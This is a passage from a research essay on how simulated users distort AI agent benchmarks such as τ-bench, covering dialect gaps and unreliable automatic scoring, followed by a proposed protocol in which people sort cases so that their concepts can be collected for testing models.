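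The simulated users made the tasks easier by giving more information at once and pushing back less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made one simulator behave more like people in some respects but less like them overall.

The automatic scoring was also unreliable. τ-bench marked some conversations as failures, but the human customers judged 71% of those successful. A test of concept mismatch should judge the result by what the user wanted, because a list can match the expected database entry and still be wrong for the manager.

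Results also depend on which model plays the user and which people it stands in for. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded on 67% of τ-bench's shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers then chose 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time on average with simulated users. With real users in the United States, the agent succeeded 51% of the time for speakers of Standard American English but 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with simulated users therefore gave about the right average success rate for Standard American English speakers but overstated it for African American Vernacular English speakers.

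On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed all five attempts with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with people. Some of this gap is expected, because tasks chosen for those failures will include some that the agent failed by bad luck.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable to simulated users. It covers 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. When simulators had a profile of each user's background and message style, the simulators' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings.

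Testing with several simulators is a partial safeguard. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users and then had people compare them. Some of the gains didn't carry over to people, and tests with unfamiliar simulators showed the same problem. But Zhou and colleagues warn that agreement among simulators can't replace a check with people. In tests of concept mismatch, the simulators might all give a word the same usual meaning.

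Zhou and colleagues score simulators on conversational behaviour, task success and ratings, so a simulator could score well and still sort every case the same way as the tested model. Even the real people in the two τ-bench studies played customers from written instructions, so the tasks didn't depend on their own concepts.

### Letting people supply the concepts

Researchers could collect the concepts from people before testing any model. They would recruit people who use the words in their work, such as shop managers, and have each person sort cases without seeing a definition. Most cases should lie near the edges of the category, where people differ most. If 50 people each sorted 60 cases for each of four words, they would supply 200 concepts. At ten seconds a case, this would take each person 40 minutes.

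People sometimes answer wrongly by accident, so the researchers should ask a person again about every case on which the person and the model differ, and drop the case if the two answers conflict. If about 6% of answers are slips and they occur independently, about 0.4% of the repeated cases that are kept would have wrong labels. Participants should also say how serious each kind of mistake would be for them, since the labels don't show whether a difference matters.

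To test the skill on missing concepts, the researchers could recruit teams that have their own jargon. They could search a large text collection for each term, as Jung and Gonen did, and check that the model sorts the team's cases no better than chance.

Labels alone aren't enough to answer every question a model might ask, such as "Does the date of the last order matter?" Participants could write short notes on how they chose their labels, and a simulated user could answer general questions from those notes alone. The researchers would then repeat some items from each version with the original participants answering live. Each participant would mark the mistakes in the finished lists without knowing which model had produced each list. If the models ranked differently with live answers than with simulated ones, the researchers could not rely on the simulated results.
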